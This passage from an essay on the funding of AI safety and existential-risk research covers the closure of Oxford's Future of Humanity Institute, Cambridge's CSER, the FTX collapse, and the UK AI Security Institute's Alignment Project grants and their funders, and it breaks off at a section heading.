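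Anders Sandberg, one of the first people Bostrom hired, later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). According to the report, about 60% of FHI's income up to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from private donors, and 20% from Amlin, a reinsurance company. Together they gave a little over £4 million in 11 years. FHI had several funders in this period, but it also had to do more of what they wanted. It used European Union money to study the ethics of human enhancement, and Amlin's money to study whether insurers relying on the same flawed models might fail together. Sandberg recalls that staff sometimes worked on less relevant subjects to pay the bills.

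Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller about the dangers of AI that surpasses human abilities, brought FHI much larger grants. FHI researchers won $1.8 million in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, and the European Research Council awarded them €2 million. Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history, and more than three times what Martin's school, Amlin and the private donors had given combined. It came with few restrictions, so although FHI now relied heavily on one donor, its staff had more freedom to study what they thought mattered most than when it had relied on several.

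Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors. It had become larger than the faculty it belonged to, and most of its researchers were not philosophers.

### The freeze and the closure

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had to approve appointments at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and process its grants. In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring and raising money, according to FHI's closing statement. It occasionally relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but never for long. FHI's largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Philanthropists offered to pay for a worldwide expansion of FHI's COVID-19 forecasts, but the plan involved hiring outside software engineers. This made the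 grant too difficult for the university to accept, and the expansion never happened.

By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned in March 2024 that the institute would close, from a university IT worker who needed his computer back. It closed on 16 April 2024.

Former staff mostly blame the faculty. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy. He says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. All the former staff Ough spoke to believed that the faculty had designed the freeze and related measures to throttle their work.

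The university has said very little about the closure. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In another statement, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it thanked the team and predicted that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would carry on with the subject. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the faculty in 2018, declined to comment. Nearly all the detailed evidence therefore comes from the people whose institute was closed.

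Some of those people were also critical of FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, its former administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments, used the wrong email service, and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership in his 2021 resignation letter, but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics. These admissions are more convincing than the complaints about the faculty, because the people making them had no obvious reason to exaggerate FHI's faults. But minor administrative lapses are a poor reason to stop a 40-person institute from hiring, so the faculty must have had larger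 objections that it has not made public.

A separate crisis began in January 2023, when Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish a racist email he had sent in 1996 and released it himself with an apology. The university suspended him and investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure. The freeze had started more than two years before he released the email, so the email cannot explain it, but it probably made it harder to find FHI another home.

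### Why the grants did not protect it

FHI had money but no permanent posts. Its researchers worked on contracts of two or three years, and it extended only about 30% of these contracts. Sandberg defends this policy, arguing that because Oxford could hardly ever dismiss anyone, short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people and part with those who did not fit. But the policy also meant that the faculty could empty the institute by waiting for contracts to end. Tenured professors of area studies, by contrast, kept their jobs when the US government cancelled the Title VI grants.

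FHI did not control its appointments either. Professors from outside the institute sat on its hiring panels, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to hire a senior researcher whose discipline was not philosophy. The faculty and FHI also judged researchers differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

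Critics of the Koch grants at Florida State wanted professors, not the donor, to decide whom the university hired. Oxford's philosophers had that power and used it to stop FHI from growing. This is a drawback of the usual safeguards, but not a good argument for giving donors a say in appointments. FHI did try to use its donor's influence, by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. According to staff, this was poorly received.

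An endowment might not have saved FHI. At a payout of 4.5%, £13.3 million would have yielded about £600,000 a year, enough for several permanent posts, but the university would have had to create those posts, and the philosophy faculty would probably have wanted philosophers in them. FHI needed a department that would still want its researchers after the grant ran out. Its leaders discussed moving to the physics faculty or an Oxford college, handing management to a chief executive, and leaving the university. None of these plans worked, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute in 2019 or 2020.

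### Cambridge's slower start

The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* says Tallinn's donation set it up. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, became its first executive director. Two more private sponsors then paid for workshops and for people to write grant applications, according to the centre's *CSER funding update*. An early application to the European Research Council ranked highly but failed in the final round. CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, and the centre later grew to a full-time team of 14.

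CSER's later funders have been more varied than FHI's. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supported at least two projects, including *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, which covered biological, environmental and AI risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. The Future of Life Institute gave $1 million. The last two are not fully independent of Tallinn, the founding donor, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is a major donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

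Some funding is also public. In 2026 CSER advertised a post on a programme funded by UKRI, the main British research funder (University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026)). The programme helps civil servants find and use academic research, so it pays for CSER's skill in that work rather than for the study of extinction.

CSER's position in its university is safer than FHI's was, because it works alongside centres with similar interests and no single discipline is in charge of it. Since 2023 it has belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with two other centres that study technology. One of these, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, grew out of CSER's work and started in 2016 with £10 million for ten years (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *About us*). The institute is part of Cambridge's School of Arts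 and Humanities, at the same level as the philosophy faculty.

Its leadership has been less stable. The Future of Life Institute funded a five-year director's post, and CSER said it could not have recruited anyone of the same calibre without that funding (Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*). Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took the post in July 2023. S. M. Amadae was director by May 2025 and still held the post in 2026.

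### A degree, taught on fixed terms

In 2024 CSER advertised for two assistant professors to lead what it called the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential-risk studies. The course, a one-year master's degree called the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, was due to take its first students in October 2025. CSER offered four-year contracts and expected the new professors to design the course, do most of the teaching and raise outside money (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor*, 2024). It later advertised for a third assistant professor, to start by September 2026, with funds for three years "in the first instance" (University of Cambridge, *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*). In July 2026 it advertised for a fixed-term teaching associate.

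The University of Cambridge began taking applications for a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience in September 2026, and the first students can start in October 2027. Until then, graduates of the master's course who want to continue have to find a place in another faculty.

Degree courses can make a centre less dependent on donors because students pay fees whether or not a foundation likes the research. If 20 master's students each brought the centre £10,000 a year after the university had taken its share (both figures are invented), the £200,000 would cover about three assistant professors at the salaries CSER advertised, including pensions and taxes. A course also gives the university a reason to replace a teacher who leaves. But it commits CSER to attracting students every year, and lecturers who must teach, examine, recruit and apply for grants have less time for research than FHI's staff,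 who had no teaching duties.

Donors still matter more than fees. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) says on its fundraising page, *Support us*, that none of its work would be possible without donors.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute took a more conventional approach than FHI. Its philosophers and economists, and later psychologists, studied how people can do the most good, which led many of them to work on extinction and the far future. The institute's founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosopher. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, was on leave from a post at the University of Toronto (Vivalt, in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*). Open Philanthropy was a major funder, and two of its grants, together worth £2.4 million, paid for operating costs.

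In November 2024 Ough pointed out that the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand. It closed eight months later. GPI's *History of GPI* records the closure without explaining it, so money, the faculty and the staff's own plans are all possible causes. The closure still weakens the idea that FHI would have been safe if it had behaved better and published in the right journals, because GPI did publish in them and lasted only seven years.

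It may have left more behind in ordinary departments, however. Young economists who worked there before starting their doctorates went on to Stanford, Chicago, MIT, the London School of Economics and elsewhere. Some of them may become professors who study long-term risks on a university salary, as graduates of the behavioral economics summer institutes did with psychology. It will take about a decade to find out how many stay interested.

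Open Philanthropy also helped start two American centres, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, was already a professor of computer science there. If the centre's grants ended, it might close, but Russell would keep his job and could still supervise students.

### The collapse of FTX

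In 2022 the field briefly seemed to have found a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible. His FTX Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. At the time FHI shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Ough writes that for one summer every other person there seemed to be travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried lived. Hammond remembered the mood as "pretty buoyant". Toby Ord, a senior philosopher at FHI, was among the few reluctant to get involved.

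FTX went bankrupt in November, after it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded its customers. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably not be able to pay many of the grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost funding, which made it more important to the field.

Open Philanthropy also raised its standard for funding. It had paid for Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford used for conferences and workshops. Max Daniel, who reviewed the project at Open Philanthropy, later wrote that the running costs clearly exceeded what it would now pay for the benefits, though they would have been comfortably justified by the standard it used before November 2022. The date suggests that FTX's collapse was one reason for the change, but shares in Facebook's parent company, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money, had also fallen sharply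 that year. In either case, a grantee with a sound project could lose its funding because of market events unrelated to its work.

When FTX collapsed, FHI already could not spend the money it had, and the faculty had restricted its fundraising two years earlier, so the collapse is a poor explanation for the institute's closure. FTX hurt FHI mainly by association, when it needed support within the university. The new organisations outside universities were more exposed, since many had no endowment, no students and no department to lend them a few months' salaries.

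### Where the papers appear

Existential-risk researchers publish mostly in the journals of other fields. FHI's staff wrote for *Risk Analysis*, *Global Policy* and the *Journal of Risk Research*. The Global Priorities Institute's philosophers published in *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and its affiliated economists published in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. The literature is so scattered that researchers have used volunteers and machine learning to compile a continually updated bibliography, described in *Futures* in 2020 (doc.surf's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*). CSER runs the Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, where people from different disciplines can meet.

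This arrangement is better for the field's intellectual independence than for its identity. A referee for *Ethics* has no obligation to Open Philanthropy and no reason to favour the field's assumptions. David Thorstad, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute, published a paper in *Ethics* in 2024 on mistakes in how people calculate the value of reducing existential risk. But the same referee will judge a paper as philosophy. An article that combines volcanology, food supplies and international law may be what the field needs and still have no obvious journal to publish it, whereas cognitive scientists had their own journal for work that combined disciplines.

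### Reluctant universities or impatient donors?

Universities' resistance to an unusual field may help explain the shortage of permanent posts, though reactions varied between universities and within Oxford. FHI and GovAI are good evidence of this resistance. GovAI left Oxford to escape the faculty's restrictions and has since grown, running training programmes in London and Washington in 2025. But Oxford's Martin School paid for FHI's first decade and now employs Ord, and Cambridge moved CSER into a larger institute and approved two degrees.

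The other explanation is that donors preferred fast, flexible organisations outside universities. This is only partly true of Open Philanthropy, which gave Oxford's philosophers their largest donation ever but, like most of the field's donors, funded fixed-term work rather than permanent posts. FHI's leaders wanted flexibility too. Bostrom complained that the faculty's idea of hiring was to replace one teacher of ancient philosophy with another after 40 years, whereas he wanted to be able to change subjects. But hiring this way also makes a university slow to drop a field once it has taken it up.

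The two explanations reinforced each other. A donor who has watched a university take 308 emails to process a small grant will be tempted to fund a nonprofit next time, and a faculty that sees an institute depend on short grants has little reason to promise its staff permanent jobs. Neither side seems to have made tenure lines a priority between 2018 and 2022, when money was plentiful and the chance of getting them was probably best.

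In March 2025, less than a year after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy recommended £4.25 million over four years for a programme on the technical side of AI governance at the Oxford Martin School (Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* (2025)). The money is for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty.

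## Government institutes and public grants for AI safety research

Federal agencies replaced the Rockefeller Foundation in molecular biology partly because they could offer scientists much more money. Several governments now fund AI safety research, but mostly at institutes whose own staff test AI models for dangerous abilities. The clearest exceptions are in Britain, where the government's AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, launched a grant scheme called the Alignment Project in July 2025. It announced 60 grantees the following February, when the fund stood at £27 million, and has not held a second round. During 2026 the institute's chief scientist and some of his colleagues left to found a nonprofit, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than four times the value of the 60 grants combined.

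### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants first filled in a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem and their solution, 500 on results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Institute staff judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and useful in practice, and whether the team could deliver it, then shortlisted 101 proposals.

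Each shortlisted team then had about a month to write a full proposal. A "research sponsor" from the institute helped with the method, the risks and the budget. The sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the proposals, because the institute did not want people to argue for work they had helped to write. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each of the project's funders could also score the proposals by its own criteria.

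The Alignment Project gave grants to about one in 13 applicants, but to nearly 60% of the teams it shortlisted. Most of the selection therefore happened in the first stage, when the institute's staff cut 800 short application forms to 101. Unlike the NIH, the project brought in outside experts only after this cut. That probably saved a lot of time, and it gave a small team of civil servants much of the power that reviewers have in an established field.

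Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, averaged about £450,000, and went to projects in eight countries. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are working with colleagues on rules and incentives for controlling AI systems. Among other things, they are studying how designers could use the fact that an AI system, unlike a person, can forget on command. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might help developers better predict what kind of model they will get.

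Like Warren Weaver's grants in biology, the Alignment Project's grants pay established academics to apply the tools of another subject to a new problem. The academics will keep their university salaries when the grants end, but nobody can yet tell whether they will keep working on alignment. Weaver's grants usually lasted longer than the two-year maximum the Alignment Project recommended.

### What a grant pays for

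The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* states that grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries, and that a university can add 20% of its labour costs for overheads. In a hypothetical example, a professor with a grant of £450,000 for 18 months could hire three postdoctoral researchers at £60,000 a year each, including pensions and taxes, for a total of £270,000. The university would add £54,000 for overheads, leaving £126,000 for computing, travel and some of the professor's time.

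The money arrives monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones, so the host has to pay the first salaries itself. This is easy for a university but may be hard for a small nonprofit, although the institute was willing to consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out other limits. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. The contract is with the university, and it ends if the researcher moves to another one. A grant can pay a doctoral student for work on the project but is not meant to cover a whole four-year PhD, and the cost rules exclude training. Projects were supposed to begin about two weeks after the contract was signed. When someone at the webinar for applicants asked how to recruit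 people in that time, the institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetable.

These terms suit researchers who already have a post and a team, but they do little to train new ones. The federal language fellowships trained new researchers in area studies, and the summer institutes did the same in behavioral economics.

Public money does not automatically come with fewer restrictions than a donor's. The Alignment Project pays by milestone, and the AI Security Institute told applicants to clarify any publication requirements with their funder before releasing results, because funders' expectations might differ. Open Philanthropy's largest grant to the Future of Humanity Institute came with fewer restrictions. In practice the difference may be small. Milestone reports are used to check whether a team has done the work, and the AI Security Institute expected its standard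 reporting rules to apply in general, with extra restrictions mostly for investor-backed companies.

### Sixteen funders

The institute leads the project with support from 15 other organisations. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists them, and they fall roughly into three groups.

| Kind of funder | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | UK AI Security Institute, Canadian AI Safety Institute, Australian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) |
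| Technology companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services |
| Charities, research organisations and investors | Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

Coefficient Giving, the one donor the field has relied on, is not listed as a funder of the project's £27 million fund. The fund therefore makes the field more financially independent, but it replaces some of the dependence on that donor with money from companies whose products the researchers are supposed to make safe.

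OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21% of the £27 million total. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government's press release of July 2025. If the total includes those credits, which is unclear, the two companies may have supplied as much as 39% of it, before counting anything from Microsoft or Anthropic. The announcements do not break down the rest, so the taxpayers' share cannot be calculated.

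The project is more clearly public in how it is run. Civil servants set the topics and chose the shortlist, and any university researcher could apply. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence selection and only increased the number of already-vetted projects the fund could afford. This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI joined months after the deadline for full proposals. It also paid through an intermediary, Renaissance Philanthropy. In a later round, applicants would know from the start that OpenAI was paying, and each funder could still use its own criteria unless the institute changed that rule.

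One of the grants is weak evidence against the suspicion that companies want only research that is harmless to them. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received money to develop "Scientist AI", a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. The system is a rival to the autonomous agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A grant to investigate one of the companies by name, or to study whether it should stop training larger models, would be a stronger test.

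Critics have also questioned the size of the fund. DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million a "rounding error" compared with the trillions going into AI development. OpenAI was then close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and its contribution to the fund was less than a thousandth of 1% of that valuation. The fund looks larger by academic standards. At about $36 million, it is roughly 50% more than the American genome institute set aside for ethics research in 2023. But the institute's set-aside recurs every year, and no law requires Britain to repeat the Alignment Project.

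### The round that did not open

The government's press release announcing the first grants, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), promised a second round for the summer. On the project's website, the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* repeated the promise and invited researchers to check back. By August the institute had replaced this with a notice that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

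The institute gave no reason in its notice. It may have lacked the money or the staff. A round on this scale takes a lot of expert time, since staff have to read hundreds of forms, help about 100 teams rewrite their proposals, and then hold regular calls with 60 of them. The team that had done this work was losing some of its senior members that year.

A postponed competition does more damage in AI safety than in an established field, where a rejected or late applicant can turn to another agency. An economist who spent the spring developing an idea for the summer round would have had few other public funders to approach, so the natural alternative was a private donor. A head of department deciding whether to hire someone in alignment would also have learned that the largest public grant scheme in the subject might run only once.

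### Resolution

Geoffrey Irving joined the institute from Google DeepMind and became its chief scientist. In 2026 he announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to move back to the San Francisco area for family reasons, and that he would start a nonprofit for alignment research. He called the institute his favourite job so far, encouraged people to apply for his post, and said he would stay on as an adviser. He also thought the friction of working inside government had decreased in many ways.

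When he left DeepMind, he believed that most of the technical safety work he cared about was best done inside an AI company, with its models and computers. He now calls this "a bad take", because safety teams in companies tend to try a fairly narrow range of approaches.

Two colleagues from the institute's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, are also founders of the nonprofit, and more researchers from the institute are joining. The other founders come from Timaeus, a small group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how AI systems learn. They first called the nonprofit Sequent and then renamed it Resolution. In its launch announcement, Resolution planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to work on several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, using AI to automate much of the research. Its founders want better reasons to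 expect that a superintelligent system will be safe before anyone trains one.

Resolution initially hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving offered $108 million, plus another $52 million if Resolution hires successfully and needs the computing power. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution |
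|---|---|---|
| Amount | £27 million (about $36 million) | $160 million, including $52 million with conditions |
| Recipients | 60 projects | One organisation, which will pass on a small part |
| Time to a decision | Eight to ten weeks planned, from the deadline for the first form | Six weeks from the first conversation |
| Pay | The host's normal payroll costs | "Well above nonprofit and academic norms" |

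The difference in speed is smaller than one might expect. The institute planned to give applicants the result between 5 and 19 November 2025, eight to ten weeks after they submitted their first forms, which is fast for a government. It did not announce the grantees publicly until 20 February, and some may have waited longer than planned. It also had to compare hundreds of strangers, while Coefficient Giving had to judge one proposal from people with long records in the field. When a donor skips a competition, nobody learns whether another group would have used the money better.

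The difference in scale matters more. Resolution's grant is about 265 times the average Alignment Project grant. It comes to $2.7 million per person for a staff of 60, the middle of Resolution's hiring target, though a large part will go to computing. Unlike in molecular biology after the war, the founding donor in alignment research can still outspend the largest public competition with one grant, and hire some of the people who ran it.

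Pay is harder to compare, because Resolution gave no salaries in its announcement and said only that it will not match the shares that AI companies offer. Public funders are less able to compete on pay. ARIA, for example, covers its grantees' salaries and pension contributions but not bonuses or share-based pay. Universities have their own pay scales, so one could not easily use an Alignment Project grant to pay a postdoctoral researcher twice the normal rate.

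Resolution gives two reasons for staying outside the AI companies. Its staff might find that alignment is very difficult and "need to yell", which is easier from outside, and they want to avoid being drawn into the same urgent work as everybody else. Both reasons also apply to depending on a sole funder. Coefficient Giving is much less likely than an AI company to object if Resolution reports that alignment is going badly, because it funds the field out of worry about AI. It might be less pleased to hear that large grants for automated alignment research were a mistake. Resolution gives its research directors a lot of freedom over topics and hiring, which should help its staff disagree with one another, but they would all lose their jobs if the funder left.

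The organisation wants to raise money from several sources once it has shown some success. It expects new donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic's shares go on sale. It would then depend less on Coefficient Giving but more on fortunes made in AI.

The founders of Resolution, a new nonprofit, acknowledge that it will compete with other groups for scarce experienced researchers. It does not plan to hire people so early in their careers that they need much supervision, and the founders acknowledge that this could reduce those people's opportunities. The Alignment Project, the largest public fund, has a similar gap in its rules on PhDs and training, so neither organization does much to train future researchers.

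### £120 million for the institute

On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the amount as $161 million, almost exactly what Coefficient Giving had promised Resolution. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the money as support for the institute's "testing and research" and for developing technical standards, but its description does not mention grants to outsiders.

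The institute's own work is valuable. Its more than 100 technical staff have found dozens of weaknesses in AI models before release, and several other national institutes use its free software for testing models. It also offers safety researchers jobs that neither a donor nor an AI company pays for. A researcher there who publishes a criticism of Coefficient Giving's priorities is unlikely to lose their job for it.

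An academic field needs people in university posts who can choose their own questions, supervise doctoral students and apply for another grant when the first one ends. Testing models inside a government institute does not create such posts, so a government could multiply the institute's budget by ten without adding a single lectureship. If the institute reserved 20% of the new money for outside grants, it would have £24 million for them, enough to repeat most of the first round.

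Its known grant schemes are much smaller than its new budget:

| Programme | Sum | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, including private money | 60, of up to £1 million |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Up to £200,000 each |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | About £4 million | 20, of up to £200,000 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | To universities, nonprofits and independent researchers |

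The first three schemes belong to the AI Security Institute. Its *Grants* describes the Systemic AI Safety Grants as the institute's first scheme, for research on what could go wrong when hospitals, banks or power grids rely on AI. Most of the money went to university teams, and Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, puts the total at about £4 million. The Challenge Fund pays for work on misuse and on protecting AI systems from attack, among other subjects. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* puts the fund at £5 million. The three schemes together come to £36 million, or 30% of the £120 million, even counting all the money from the companies and charities.

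At ARIA, the public agency for high-risk research, the programme director instead chose a technical idea and paid mathematicians and computer scientists to develop it. They are designing formal languages in which people, and later AI systems, could describe part of the world, state what would count as safe, and check a proof that a system meets that standard. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams at Oxford, Edinburgh, York, Bristol and other universities, as well as in Pisa and Tallinn, and a few researchers with no university post. Many of these researchers work in long-established branches of mathematics and logic. They could keep publishing in those subjects' journals if ARIA lost interest in AI, though they might then stop thinking about AI safety.

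### Public money outside Britain

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up institutes similar to Britain's. The Canadian and Australian institutes contribute to the Alignment Project, as does CIFAR, but the announcements do not list their shares. A joint fund lets small countries support alignment research without organising their own competitions. Because the fund is shared, the British institute's decision not to hold a second round also affected researchers far beyond Britain.

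The United States could change the field's finances more than any other country, since it has the largest public research budgets and many of the leading computer science departments. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme on safe AI systems that Open Philanthropy co-funded. Co-funding is a sensible way for a donor to start handing a field over to a public agency, because university researchers can apply to an agency they already know and its reviewers get used to judging the subject. The handover happens only if the agency keeps funding the field after the donor stops.

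American researchers have less reason to count on that now. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July 2026 that federal research funding would fall in 2027. The same day, the government promised $5 billion for AI in science. That money is for research awards, data sets and laboratories that use AI to make discoveries, and very little of it has to go to research on whether AI is safe. When members of Congress also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government had held up, he said he did not know the details.

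A proposed rule would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, decide which proposals win federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Kratsios defended the change by arguing that too few grants now support groundbreaking ideas, and said the NSF would still choose on merit. He has a point that reviewers are too cautious, a complaint critics of peer review have made for decades. But after the cancellation of the Title VI grants, researchers have good reason to fear that appointees would also consider whether the government favoured a subject. That would be a risk for AI safety, whose standing with governments has risen and fallen within a few years.

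### Changing priorities

Britain has been steadier than the United States, but its emphasis has also moved toward security. The government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. ARIA's programme now aims to use teams of AI agents to check critical computer systems and the machines they control, and its open call for proposals is about cybersecurity. The October 2026 package for AI safety and British technology firms came to more than £700 million, according to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*. It included £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in important computer networks.

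A minister can defend these choices because hackers already use AI and voters can see what a cyber attack does to a hospital. In a speech, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, compared the institute to the factory inspectors whom Parliament created in 1833 (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Inspection is a good model for testing what companies sell today, but a poor one for funding a mathematician whose work on alignment may be useful in ten years or never.

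Some of the institute's supporters think it should not fund research at all. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) praise its record but argue that its technical staff are its most important asset and that becoming a research funder would overstretch them. They would prefer that it develop research programmes with ARIA on a few neglected subjects. The first round supports their worry about staff, which is a reason to have another body run the competition, such as UKRI, whose main business is distributing research money. UKRI's ordinary reviewers might be less interested in alignment than the institute's staff were, but they would probably still be reviewing proposals the following year.

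### Access to models

The institute's testing also depends on the companies, because it has no legal power to make them share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the companies restored access after 17 days. The episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's main activity with a request.

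This affects in-house work much more than grants. Bergemann and Morris can study incentives without an unreleased model, and most of ARIA's mathematicians don't need one either. Experimental researchers are affected more, because they need computing credits from Amazon and access to models that companies may decide to keep private. Changing the funder would not solve this. Resolution expects to have to spend heavily on security before AI companies trust it with their best models, which it gives as one reason for being large.

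The less visible danger is that the government will avoid annoying the companies because it needs their goodwill. There is no evidence that the institute has turned down a grant for this reason. Narayan said in October that the government would legislate wherever necessary, and a law on access would remove much of the temptation. Meanwhile, the government and the companies are becoming closer. The new AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit, will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits, model access and technical help from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) adds that the government wants philanthropists to contribute too. Credits cost a company less than their list price, so the companies' real share is smaller than it looks. But a lab that builds its methods around two companies' models will find it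 hard to stop using them.

### The same few people

Most of the people who judge alignment research already know one another. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the donor-funded nonprofit Redwood Research. It also includes a scientist from Google DeepMind, which has a research partnership with the institute, and Bengio, whose LawZero won one of the 60 grants. An advisory board does not award the money, and the institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. Bengio is one of the most cited computer scientists alive, so LawZero would have been a strong applicant anyway. Even so, a losing applicant could reasonably want to know whether he took part in the discussion.

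Irving has links to almost all of the field's employers. He has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, led research at the government institute, and now runs an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving while continuing to advise the institute. His colleagues who helped to run the public competition will have a small budget at Resolution for grants to other researchers. Nobody has done anything improper, and a new funder would want to consult people with this experience. But if the same small group recommends projects to both the government and the main private donor, both may reject an applicant because the group considers the applicant mistaken.

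A larger pool of reviewers would help more than another rule about conflicts of interest. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed a job leading part of its alignment work and an invitation to prospective research directors, so some of the next reviewers may be new. The first round also brought into the field dozens of economists, physicists and mathematicians who now know the subject well enough to review research on it and have careers elsewhere.

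## AI safety's absorption into computer science and AI companies

Economics departments absorbed behavioral economists by hiring them into jobs that already existed. Computer science departments can do the same with AI safety researchers, and the main computer science conferences now accept more than a thousand safety papers a year. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ safety researchers to study the dangers of the companies' own products, and people who have grown rich from AI are becoming the field's new donors.

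### Safety papers at the main conferences

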